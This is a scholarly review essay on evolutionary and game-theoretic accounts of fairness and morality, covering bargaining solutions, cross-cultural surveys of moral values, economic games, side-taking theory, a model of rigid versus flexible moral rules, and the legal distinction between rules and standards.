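In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) gives fairness a more specific evolutionary role. He starts from the folk theorem. According to this result, two people who deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain any feasible outcome that both prefer to not cooperating, because each can respond to cheating by withdrawing cooperation. Any split of the jam money that gives Ana between $50 and $80 would therefore be stable, except perhaps the two extremes. Binmore concludes that the hard problem for our ancestors was to settle on one of these many equilibria. He thinks fairness norms evolved to do this without a fight or a boss, much as guests at a polite dinner party divide a scarce dish without discussing it.

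On his account, people do this by unconsciously applying something like John Rawls's original position, in which everyone chooses social arrangements without knowing which place in society they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that such a choice leads to maximising a total of everyone's welfare. Binmore replies that this works only if someone enforces the imaginary agreement. Without an enforcer, people will keep to it only if that pays, and he argues that the result is then the egalitarian bargaining solution. It gives two people, A and B, gains g such that

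g(A)/w(A) = g(B)/w(B).

The weights w, which Binmore calls social indices, represent how worthy a society considers each person in a given context. The equation agrees with a finding in psychology that people regard a division as fair when gains are proportional to worth. Here is how the rules apply to Fay and Gus if they can split tokens:

| Rule | Fay's tokens | Gus's tokens | Fay's gain | Gus's gain |
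|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 0 | 10 | $0 | $20 |
| Nash solution | 5 | 5 | $5 | $10 |
| Egalitarian, equal indices | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| Egalitarian, Gus's index twice Fay's | 5 | 5 | $5 | $10 |

Binmore suggests that the indices began as degrees of kinship in families that shared food, so that a cousin counted for one eighth as much as oneself. In his account, people later treated strangers as relatives too, with each culture setting the degree. This would explain why societies share a sense of fairness but disagree about what is fair. But letting the indices vary also makes the theory hard to test, because the right indices can make the egalitarian solution match any efficient division from which both people gain. Binmore proposes a constraint on them. He expects cultural evolution in a stable setting to adjust the indices until the egalitarian solution coincides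 with the Nash solution. In the example of Fay and Gus, Gus's index would become twice Fay's.

He reports that the pure hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the last century, from Greenland to the Kalahari, tolerated no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. He infers that the underlying structure of fairness is innate, like that of language. The inference seems too strong. Hunters with unreliable luck would have reason to share meat as insurance, whether or not they thought in terms of anything like the original position.

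Binmore also assumes that people cheat whenever they benefit from it. As evidence, he notes that nearly all laboratory subjects stop cooperating after playing the prisoner's dilemma for money about ten times. The economist Herbert Gintis, in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, rejects that assumption and denies that moral rules are solutions to Nash's problem. He thinks evolution gave people emotions that make them care about reciprocity and about their group for its own sake.

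### From reputation to the Nash solution

André, Debove and colleagues (2022) derive Nash's formula in a different way. In Le Pargneux's account of their argument in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), people benefit from being known as good partners, so they need to make sure that others do not regret having cooperated with them. Anyone dividing a gain therefore faces a trade-off, because taking more benefits them immediately but damages their reputation. The partner's regret depends partly on what the partner gave up to take part. In a two-player model of this trade-off, evolution leads individuals to behave according to the generalised Nash bargaining solution.

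In its usual form, the generalised solution raises each person's gain to a power before multiplying, so one person's gain can count for more. If Fay's gain is raised to the power 0.6 and Gus's to the power 0.4, she gets six of the ten tokens. Equal powers give the ordinary Nash solution.

André and colleagues propose, on the basis of this model, that the function of moral thinking in general is to work out this solution, and that people feel departures from it as violations of a duty. They apply the idea to ownership, violence, obligations to relatives and obedience to authority as well as to sharing. A two-player model is weak support for such a broad claim. The model does have an advantage over Binmore's account, because concern for reputation itself selects the outcome and no separate device is needed. But predicting the outcome of a particular case requires an independent way to determine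 the powers, since any efficient split from which both people gain fits the formula for some choice of powers.

In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) argue that most evolutionary models equate fairness with equality and may be unable to explain why unequal shares sometimes seem fair. Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that people who bargain in a variety of situations will keep their gains in fixed proportions, but he could not determine what the proportions should be. In Debove and colleagues' model, people can choose partners, and what each person could get from other partners determines the proportions.

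### Do people call these divisions fair?

The experiments with a single dollar cannot help us choose between the formulas, because the Nash solution and the egalitarian solution with equal indices both give equal shares when two people are in identical positions. Cases with unequal positions are more informative. Levine and colleagues cite four studies in which people's divisions came close to the Nash solution and the participants considered them fair. They also think that five tokens each is probably closer to ordinary intuitions about fairness than giving all ten to Gus.

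Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people directly about the morality of two outcomes that Nash's theory treats as rational. More than 80% considered one of them immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer for the other. Two scenarios cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that people do not approve of an outcome just because rational bargainers would reach it. Participants in the earlier studies may have called their divisions fair partly because they had just agreed to them.

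Another difficulty is that the students in the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues held three different views of fairness, but a formula whose only inputs are gains and outside options would recommend the same division to all of them. One could give each student a different set of weights, but then the weights would contain the whole disagreement and the formula would not help resolve it.

### Power, onlookers and resentment

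D'Arms and colleagues doubt that the cake game resembles anything common in human prehistory, partly because nothing in nature corresponds to the referee. They accept that one could read the game more loosely, with claims totalling more than 100% standing for an argument during which the food spoils or a fight that does more harm than the food is worth. In his *Reply to critics* (1999), Skyrms maintains that the game applies quite generally to social exchange and matters at least as much as the prisoner's dilemma.

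The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, thinks the looser reading still leaves out the most important fact, that one party could usually have taken what it wanted. He argues that bargaining became possible only after groups found ways to restrain force, and that alliances played a large part in this. Suppose three animals have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The strongest can take everything from either of the others alone, but the two weaker animals have a combined strength of 7 and can displace it together. How much the weakest can then demand depends on who else might want it as an ally.

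Onlookers complicate this further, because what they see an animal accept affects whether they later choose it as a partner. A weak animal that accepts a fifth of the food and is chosen ten times does better than one that insists on half and is chosen three times. Skyrms concedes part of this point in his book, saying he would have written a longer one if he had known of a good account of how coalitions form.

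Nash's formula can take account of unequal power, since it includes what each person would have without an agreement. But it favours whoever would have more. If Fay would go hungry without a deal and Gus would hardly notice, the formula favours Gus. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power are still owed basic rights. Power also affects what counts as fair in Binmore's theory. Le Pargneux quotes him as writing that the indices reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure".

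Binmore presents this as a description of how fairness norms work, and it may well be an accurate one. For example, he mentions that a poor relation at an eighteenth-century table was expected to take a small portion. But it is much less plausible as a definition of fairness. People often call a deal unfair because one side was too desperate to refuse it, and someone who defined a fair deal as the Nash solution could not make that complaint.

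Kitcher also objects, much as Hodgson does, that the cake models explain behaviour without explaining the concept. They show why a greedy newcomer would fail in a population of people who demand half, but not why the others would resent her or see what she did as different from any other conflict of interest. Skyrms claimed only that he had perhaps found the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice, and the models support that modest claim. The sense of duty that André and colleagues describe is closer to what Kitcher asks for, but it is not part of their model, which contains only payoffs and reputations. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, argues that modellers should first specify which conception of morality they want to explain. He proposes one on which moral concepts are closely connected with emotions, and offers a simulation to show that such a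 conception can be modelled.

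## What is the evidence that morality exists to secure cooperation?

Evidence that gains from cooperation produced moral norms has to come from the norms people hold. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has developed an unusually detailed theory to test. His theory, morality as cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Because there are several such problems, Curry expects to find several kinds of moral value, all regarded as good in every society.

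### Seven problems and seven values

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) lists seven problems of cooperation. Four have come up already: helping relatives, coordinating with a group, exchanging favours when either side could cheat, and dividing something that two people both want. In the theory, these give rise to family values, group loyalty, reciprocity and fairness, respectively.

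The other three values also come from conflicts over resources. Suppose two people want a fishing spot worth 4, and losing a fight over it costs 10. If they always fight and each has an even chance of winning, they average (4 − 10)/2 = −3. They do better if they compare strength first and the weaker one backs down. Curry and colleagues trace two values to such contests, bravery in displaying strength and respect in giving way to a superior. Another solution, which corresponds to respect for property, is to leave the spot to whoever was there first. If each arrives first half the time, both average 2 without fighting.

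In these cases the cooperation surplus consists of the losses both sides avoid by not fighting, so the theory counts obeying a chief or displaying toughness as cooperation. It therefore covers much more of ordinary morality than the reputation models do.

### The study of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the theory on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). They used a stratified random sample of 60 well-documented societies from six regions. They collected paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labelled as being about ethics and norms, and found more by searching for moral words together with terms such as "loyalty", "courage" and "steal". This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

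Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs with relevant material, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 presented the behaviour as morally good.

| Problem | Value | Paragraphs approving | Societies (of 60) |
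|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Family values | 214 | 47 |
| Coordinating with a group | Group loyalty | 127 | 44 |
| Exchanging favours | Reciprocity | 151 | 43 |
| Contests: displaying strength | Bravery | 101 | 32 |
| Contests: giving way | Respect | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 17 | 9 |
| Recognising prior possession | Property | 218 | 54 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admire open theft because it shows dominance, although seven other paragraphs show them approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues think that one cooperative value, the display of strength, overrode another, respect for property. They generally expect people to condemn a cooperative act only when it obstructs some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

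The evidence is thinnest for fairness, which was found in only nine societies. This is partly because the coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. Ethnographers often reported praise for "sharing", but it was rarely clear who was sharing with whom. The coders also found fairness hard to recognise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between their first ratings was 0.14 for fairness and 0.58 overall. Some cases were clear, however. The Kapauku of New Guinea, for example, call their idea of justice "uta-uta", or "half-half". Theorists have done more to formalise fairness than any other value, but approval of fair division in general is not evidence for any particular formula, such as Nash's.

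### Machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed words for each of the seven virtues and the corresponding vices, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "cowardly" for a lack of heroism, then expanded the lists with a lexical database and removed irrelevant words. For each of 9,653 paragraphs labelled as ethics, the computer calculated the percentage of words from each list.

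Regional differences were small. Words for heroism varied most, making up 0.91% of the text in paragraphs about European societies and 0.27% in those about North American ones. Words for deference ranged from 0.38% in Oceania to 0.13% in South America. Region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in any value, and the way people made their living for about 2%. Words for heroism were more than twice as common in paragraphs about herders as in those about people who combined herding with farming.

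Alfano and colleagues validated the method against the human coding of 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. The word counts correctly predicted whether a value was present about 80% of the time, which is not a high score when a value is rare. Family values appeared in only 138 of these paragraphs, so marking every paragraph "absent" would have been correct 94% of the time. The model found 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 others, so fewer than one in five of the paragraphs it flagged contained family values. The method detected fairness in 58% of the original societies, compared with 15% for the human coders.

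Alfano and colleagues argue that the seven values are probably about as common in the other 196 societies as in the original 60, because the word frequencies are similar. This seems reasonable, but word counts cannot distinguish praise of family loyalty from criticism of it, so the study does not test the prediction that every society approves of all seven.

They also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and that their heroes are healers. Others described admiration for daring theft among the Bedouin, the Pashtun, Greek shepherds and the Wogeo of New Guinea. Alfano and colleagues see these as conflicts between values, not outright rejections of any of them. The archive also has weaknesses. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation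 in 15 cultures, warns that databases of coded ethnographies suffer from systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

### Is everything moral cooperative?

Despite these problems, the two surveys make it likely that people in most societies approve of most of these kinds of cooperation. They provide little evidence for the theory's further claim that morality consists of solutions to cooperative problems, because the coders looked only for the seven values. A society's praise for chastity or its ban on a certain food would not have appeared in the results. Curry and colleagues report finding several values they did not code, including industriousness, honesty, chastity and hospitality. On its web page *About the Lab*, the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty as values the theory has yet to explain, and asks whether there might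 be "more to morality than cooperation".

A study is more informative here if coders can answer "none of these". In *Seek First the Kingdom of Cooperation* (Söderholm, Nikki and colleagues, 2025), five people with expertise in biblical studies coded 102 passages from the Sermon on the Mount, a collection of Jesus's moral teachings. They could assign each passage one or two of the seven values, or mark it as a moral statement that fitted none. Of the 533 codes they assigned, 88% were among the seven. However, 48 passages received the "none" answer from at least one coder, and two of the coders gave 57 of the 65 such answers. Agreement between coders was barely better than chance, at 0.124 on a similar scale. They found five different values in a single warning about false prophets in sheep's clothing.

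Some of this disagreement arises because the Sermon is full of metaphor, but the disagreement still matters for formalisation. There may be an exact model of reciprocity, but it does not yet show how to apply the concept to a described situation if experts cannot agree on which sentences are about reciprocity.

Another approach starts from a society's own rules instead of a theory. Feder (2025), in *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists*, used AI models to derive moral categories from lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment. The lists came from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent ethnographies. Human respondents and other AI models then compared the new categories with existing frameworks. Feder concludes that the approach is viable and questions whether existing theories adequately cover the moral concerns of non-Western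 societies.

In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom gives more examples of norms that seem to have little to do with cooperation. People everywhere care about what happens to the dead and about other people's sex lives. He writes that when people are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, it is hardly because they think he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also thinks that hitting someone is a basic moral wrong, not a failure to cooperate.

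Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its cooperative context, condemning assault but approving of punishment and self-defence. This is a good reply because a concept of harm that ignored context would get many cases wrong. Their explanations of sexual norms are more uneven in quality. They plausibly explain the condemnation of infidelity as disapproval of breaking an agreement, but they also suggest that men regard masturbation as shameful because it signals an inability to attract a mate. A defender of the theory can choose from seven values and allow one to override another, and so could find a cooperative reading of almost any norm. Such a reading counts as evidence only if the theory predicts the norm in advance.

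Sexual norms may also depend more on country than norms about cooperation do. Curry and colleagues cite an analysis of surveys from about 90 countries in which differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in attitudes to uncooperative acts such as lying, but 22% for sexual and reproductive matters such as homosexuality.

### Economic games in small-scale societies

Ethnographers mostly report what people praise. Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues instead studied what people do with real money, in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any positive amount, so the first would offer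 as little as possible.

No society behaved that way on average, but the differences between societies were large. Mean offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. University students in industrial countries usually offer between 40% and 50%. The Machiguenga almost never rejected low offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome obligation.

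Two features of a society predicted much of the variation in mean offers: how much people traded in markets, and how much their livelihood depended on cooperating with people outside their family. Lamalera's whalers hunt in large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules, while Machiguenga families mostly provide for themselves. In another of the games, players contribute to a common fund, and the Orma of Kenya likened it to "harambee", their practice of raising money for village projects.

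Curry and colleagues count these results as evidence that people in all 15 societies were fair. That seems generous, since a mean offer of 26% that hardly anyone refused suggests the Machiguenga had no strong norm about such offers. The link between offers and daily life is better evidence for the theory, because norms that solve local problems should vary with those problems. But 15 societies is a small sample, and causation could run the other way, since people who already have norms of fair dealing may find it easier to trade with strangers.

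### Purity and self-control

Many societies condemn pleasures that seem to harm nobody, including gluttony, drink, immodest dress and dancing. Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022) argue in *Moral disciplining* that these norms also serve cooperation. The benefits of cooperating come mainly in the long term, so people have to resist the temptation to cheat now. In the tit-for-tat example, cooperating was the better choice if partners had more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again. Someone so impatient that each round counts for half as much as the one before would need more than a two-in-three chance. People therefore have reason to worry about the self-control of those they depend on.

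According to Fitouchi and colleagues, people think that drink, drugs and unruly dancing stimulate short-term impulses and so make violence, adultery and free-riding more likely. On this account, people also think that habitual indulgence makes a person less able to resist their urges, and that fasting, sobriety and regular prayer build the discipline needed to keep promises.

The main alternative is that such norms come from disgust, which evolved to keep people away from sources of disease. Bloom regards much of sexual morality as an accidental product of disgust, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises Curry's theory for neglecting it. The self-control account better explains why people condemn alcohol and music, which few find disgusting, while disgust better explains why they condemn sex with animals. An experiment could test between the two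 explanations by persuading people that some indulgence has no effect on self-control. If Fitouchi and colleagues are right, people should then condemn the indulgence less, however disgusting they find it.

Other critics doubt that puritanical norms serve cooperation at all. The philosopher Konrad Szocik objected in a published commentary that such norms have often reinforced male dominance and excluded women. Rules about modesty and chastity usually restrict women more than men, which supports his objection, since men need self-control at least as much. It is also unclear whether following such norms improves self-control. A 2017 meta-analysis by Malte Friese and colleagues found that training improved self-control only slightly on average, and that publication bias may have inflated even this effect. If training has little effect, the account could still explain why people accept puritanical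 norms, since that depends on what they believe about self-control, but it would be harder to explain how the norms benefited societies.

The condemnation of thoughts is even harder to explain by cooperation. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Morality of mentality and culture*, replicated an earlier finding that American Protestants judge immoral thoughts as negatively as immoral actions, while American Jews do not. They also found that Americans generally condemned such thoughts less than members of the same religion in other countries did. If people condemn lustful thoughts because they might lead to adultery, they should condemn them less than adultery itself, since many such thoughts never lead to it. Religious teaching explains the Protestant result more directly, since the Sermon on the Mount likens looking at a woman lustfully to adultery.

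### Choosing sides in a dispute

Psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban think that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders choose sides in a dispute, rather than to secure cooperation. Suppose two villagers quarrel and eight others look on. If four back each side, the result may be a long and damaging fight, but if all eight back the same side, the quarrel ends quickly. They could all back the stronger party, but that would let the strong exploit everyone else. If they each backed their own friends, they would often be split. If they all oppose whoever broke a known rule, they end up on the same side without giving anyone permanent power.

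This works for any rule that everyone knows, just as Ana and Ben could meet at the market on either Saturday or Sunday. The theory therefore explains why some moral rules seem pointless or even harmful. It also explains why people judge strangers' quarrels, and why they focus more on what someone did than on the outcome.

In another comment on the 60-society study, Kristopher Smith and Kurzban point out that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five would do more good. People also say they are more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they judge the two acts equally wrong. Their moral judgment here does not seem to follow their motive to help relatives. Smith and Kurzban also cite bans on selling kidneys, which prevent deals that would benefit both buyer and seller.

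Curry and colleagues answer that evolved strategies for cooperation would be simple conditional rules rather than calculations of total benefit, and that such rules can misfire in new situations like organ transplants. They give a similar answer to an experiment in which one player had done three times as much work as the other and each, like Ana and Ben, thought the division that favoured them was fairer. If several divisions would all sustain cooperation, we can expect people to argue for the one that favours them most.

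The two theories overlap, because choosing the same side is itself a coordination problem, which Curry counts as a form of cooperation. They differ mainly over the content of moral rules. If almost any rule would let people choose the same side, it is surprising that rules in favour of reciprocity and against theft appear in so many societies. DeScioli and Kurzban can reply that people promote rules that suit them, and that most people benefit from a rule against theft, but this reply relies on much of the cooperative explanation.

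### By-product or historical invention?

The biologist Francisco Ayala argued in 2010 that moral judgment is a by-product of three abilities that evolved for other reasons: foreseeing the consequences of one's actions, judging some things better than others, and choosing between courses of action. Someone who knows that pulling a trigger will kill a person, and could refrain, can ask whether to do it. On this view, natural selection did not favour the ability to make moral judgments for its own sake, any more than it favoured the ability to do algebra. The view easily accounts for norms that have nothing to do with cooperation.

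However, Ayala was explaining only the capacity to make moral judgements. He attributed the norms people judge by to culture. Even if the capacity was a by-product, cultural evolution could still have favoured cooperative norms. Curry's theory allows for this, since he counts cultural inventions as well as instincts among the solutions to cooperative problems.

The philosopher Edouard Machery raises a more basic doubt. He accepts that every society has norms, but he thinks the idea that moral norms differ in kind from other norms is a historical invention that many cultures lack. In a 2010 article quoted by Curry and colleagues, Machery and Ron Mallon write that "we do not know whether moral norms are present in every culture".

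The 60-society study does not remove this doubt. Its coders accepted descriptions that called behaviour "good", "a duty" or "shameful", and counted the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. These terms could all apply to norms that the people concerned do not regard as specifically moral. In many cases, the ethnographer rather than the society may have supplied the word "moral". If Machery is right, formalising "fair share" or "debt" might still capture something found in many cultures, but a formal definition of "morally wrong" would describe a concept that only some of them have.

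### Findings that would separate the theories

The most useful study for Curry's theory would measure how much people in different societies benefit from each kind of cooperation, then check whether those who benefit more from one kind give more weight to the corresponding value. The word counts showed some differences between societies, but Alfano and colleagues did not test whether these benefits explain them. If moral rules exist mainly to coordinate bystanders, their content should depend less on these benefits, and people should condemn an act more readily when others might take sides in a dispute.

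Infant studies bear on Ayala's view because a specialised moral capacity might appear before general reasoning is well developed. In a 2007 experiment, most infants preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. But in 2025, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, and only about half of 567 infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. This weakens one argument for an early moral sense, though it does not show that moral judgment comes from general intelligence. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopaths judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. This suggests that judgment and motivation can be separate, and that intelligence may be enough for making moral judgments but not for caring about them.

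To test Machery's claim, researchers would have to ask people in many societies to sort norm violations in their own language, without supplying the word "moral". If people everywhere grouped similar violations together as especially serious, and as wrong regardless of what any authority says, the distinction is probably not a local invention. Feder's method comes close because it starts from a society's own lists, but those lists contain only acts that people thought the gods would punish.

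## Why are some moral rules exact and others loose?

If moral rules help people cooperate, it may matter how exact the rules are. People are good at taking circumstances into account. Most would forgive someone with diabetes who jumped a queue because she urgently needed sugar, but not someone who was merely impatient. Yet drivers must stop at red lights on empty roads, and in many subsistence societies hunters divide a kill by fixed roles, such as who struck first or who owned the harpoon, regardless of who contributed most that day. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, ask why people adopt rules that ignore circumstances they could easily consider.

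One explanation for why some moral rules are exact is that excuses are hard to check. Two roommates could agree that each will clean when it seems to be their turn, so that nobody has to scrub the bathroom while ill. But if one says she is overwhelmed with work, the other can't tell whether she is or just doesn't feel like cleaning. If they agree instead that one cleans on Sundays and the other on Thursdays, a missed day is clearly a breach.

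### A model of hidden hardship

The model begins with each person deciding once whether to contribute to a joint effort. A contributor normally loses 0.5, and the rest of the group gains 0.75 in total. A contributor in hardship, such as illness, loses 2, so the group as a whole does better if people in hardship don't contribute. Observers see who contributed, but not how much each person would lose by contributing. People who refuse because of hardship always appear to have an excuse, and in this example people who refuse without hardship appear to have one with probability 0.3.

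Each person then meets a series of strangers. A stranger who trusts the person gives up 1 so that the person gains 2. The person can return the favour on the same terms or give nothing back, in which case later strangers won't trust them. Trusting someone is worthwhile if the chance that they will return the favour is at least one half, since the stranger gives up 1 and may get 2 back.

In the model, people differ in patience, meaning how much they value a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Returning a favour lowers a person's payoff by 1 now but secures the next stranger's trust, which adds 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile for anyone whose patience is at least 0.5. Patient people are more willing both to contribute and to return favours, so a person's contributions are evidence of whether they will return a favour.

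Two cooperative norms can be equilibria. Under the rigid norm, strangers trust only contributors, while under the flexible norm they also trust people who appear to have an excuse for not contributing.

In normal conditions, someone who plans to cheat the first stranger who trusts her saves 0.5 by refusing to contribute. Under the flexible norm, refusing carries a 0.7 probability of losing that stranger's trust, which is worth 2 to her. She contributes only if her patience is at least 0.5/(0.7 × 2), or about 0.36. Under the rigid norm, she always loses the trust if she refuses, so the threshold falls to 0.5/2 = 0.25. Such people with patience between 0.25 and 0.36 contribute only under the rigid norm, where excuses don't count.

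Nobody in hardship contributes under the flexible norm, because strangers will trust them anyway. Under the rigid norm, contributing lowers their payoff by 2 now but raises it by 2 − 1 = 1 in every later round if they go on to return favours. At patience δ, those later gains are worth δ/(1 − δ), which equals the initial loss of 2 when δ is 2/3.

| Patience needed to | Flexible norm | Rigid norm |
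|---|---|---|
| Contribute in normal conditions | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Contribute in hardship | nobody does | 0.67 |
| Return a favour | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Efficiency and robustness

A norm lasts only if strangers benefit from trusting the people who count as trustworthy under it. In an example with 1,000 people, patience is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 200 people are in hardship. Under the flexible norm, all 200 have a valid excuse, and about 86 others give a false one. Only 100 of these 286, or 35%, are patient enough to return a favour. Strangers would lose by trusting them, so the flexible norm collapses.

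The rigid norm survives in the same population. About 667 people contribute, and 70% of them return favours, so trusting contributors is worthwhile. Of the 193 or so who refuse and appear to have an excuse, only about 17% would return a favour. This is partly because some excuses are false, but even a genuine excuse counts against someone here, since the most patient people contribute despite hardship.

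A more patient population can sustain a flexible norm. If 80% of people returned favours and only 10% were impatient enough to refuse without cause, 160 of the 224 people with apparent excuses (71%) would return a favour, which is enough for the norm to hold.

The rigid norm can thus sustain cooperation among more opportunists than the flexible one can, but it is less efficient. A contribution in normal conditions gains the group 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, while a contribution in hardship loses it 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which cancels the gain from five ordinary contributions. In a supplement to the paper, Lie-Panis and colleagues compare the norms across a range of conditions in which both can hold, with a fifth of people in hardship. The rigid norm lowered the average payoff from the joint effort by 33% to 71% of the maximum the group could have achieved.

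The supplement also shows that a rigid norm can persist where a flexible one would serve everyone better. This can happen even in a very patient population, where strangers would seem to gain by trusting people with excuses. If people who have once refused expect nobody to trust them again whatever they do, they have no reason to return a favour, and strangers are then right to distrust them. This result makes the model's predictions less sharp, and leaves the model better at explaining where people need rigid rules than where they will do without them.

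A rigid norm doesn't have to be useful either. The conditions for the two equilibria don't depend on the benefit of the joint effort, which is 0.75 in the example. People contribute to earn trust, so the same incentive could sustain an initiation rite or a loyalty test that helps nobody. Punishment can also stabilise rules that benefit nobody.

### Strangers, threats and invisible illnesses

Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that people will make more allowance for visible hardships than for hidden ones. They note that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on the bus, while women in early pregnancy, whose needs are comparable, rarely do. Similarly, an injury should excuse more than stress or fatigue.

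Lie-Panis and colleagues also expect rigid rules wherever people seem unreliable or have little future together. They predict stricter rules between strangers or colleagues than between friends or relatives, and stricter rules for young children, whom adults don't yet trust to use discretion. The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Those that have faced disease, scarcity or conflict tend to be "tight", meaning they have many strong norms and tolerate little deviance. Lie-Panis and colleagues suggest that threats make people focus on immediate needs, and that people who expect this of each other become less willing to accept excuses.

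In *The free-rider detection problem*, a commentary on the model, Gross (2026) contrasts a police officer who doesn't care why someone was speeding with a teacher who extends a deadline for a student with a good explanation. The model fits this contrast fairly well, since the teacher will see the student again and the officer will probably never see the driver again.

So far, though, Lie-Panis and colleagues have only fitted their model to what researchers already knew. They collected no new data, and most of their examples have other explanations. Adults may teach children simple rules because children can't follow complicated ones. Groups under threat may need strict norms simply to coordinate, as earlier accounts of tightness proposed. Moral rules may also help bystanders take the same side in a dispute, which would favour clear rules among strangers.

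People also follow rules that have no apparent point. *Why people follow rules* reports on experiments in which participants learned of an arbitrary rule, such as putting balls into a blue bucket even though a yellow one paid more. Between 55% and 62% followed such rules in several replications, and in the main experiments obeying cost participants about 48% of their potential earnings. This readiness to obey could help keep rigid rules in place whether or not false excuses are a problem.

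The prediction about visibility seems the most promising to test. Experimenters could describe two equally severe hardships that differ only in how easily someone could fake them, and ask whether people would still trust a person who had refused to help. They could then repeat the experiment with friends and strangers.

Some evidence also suggests that people adopt rigid rules for the reason given in the model. Lie-Panis and colleagues cite a 1971 English case in which homeless families had moved into empty council houses and argued that necessity excused them. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence. Lord Denning, one of the judges, explained that if the court allowed the defence, other people would imagine or invent a need to get in. One judge's reasoning can't show how older norms arose, but it shows that people sometimes see the trade-off and choose robustness.

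### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. If writing a rule costs $1,000 more than writing a standard but saves $5 in each case, the rule is cheaper after 200 cases. By this reasoning, situations that come up often should have rules, and rare ones should have standards.

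In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how precise it is. Moral rules need a similar distinction between rigidity and exactness, because a rule without exceptions can still be vague, and exceptions can themselves be exact.

| | Exact | Inexact |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Clean the kitchen every Sunday | Never be cruel |
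| Exceptions | Clean every Sunday unless your temperature is above 38°C | Clean when it is your turn unless you have a good reason |

Both norms in the model of Lie-Panis and colleagues are exact, because a fixed rule determines whom to trust based on how observers have classified each person. The flexible norm is harder to use because observers often classify people wrongly. The model therefore explains why people might reject exceptions they can't check, but it doesn't directly explain why anyone would use a vague word such as "reasonable".

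Private information matters in law as well. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator who wants banks to hold more capital, but only if this doesn't cost them too much. Only the banks know their costs. If the regulator demands "due care" and waits, it can learn from what the banks do before it decides what to require. However, a single large bank can hold little capital to make its costs look high. A rule fixed in advance removes the reason to pretend, but the regulator can then no longer base the requirement on what the banks do.

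Lie-Panis and colleagues expect large groups to have rigid rules. Kotowski and colleagues appear to contradict this, finding that standards are less open to manipulation when there are many small banks. The difference arises because their regulator sets one requirement for all banks, so a small bank's pretence has almost no effect on the requirement it will face, whereas someone who gives a neighbour a false excuse benefits personally. Large groups may therefore be able to leave a general requirement open while being strict about individual excuses.

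### Agreeing without settling everything

People also leave terms open because they can't, or would rather not, settle every case in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review what economists and legal scholars have learned about gaps in contracts, to apply it to designing goals for AI systems. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. Some gaps exist because nobody thought of a case, writing it down would cost too much, or a court couldn't verify what happened.

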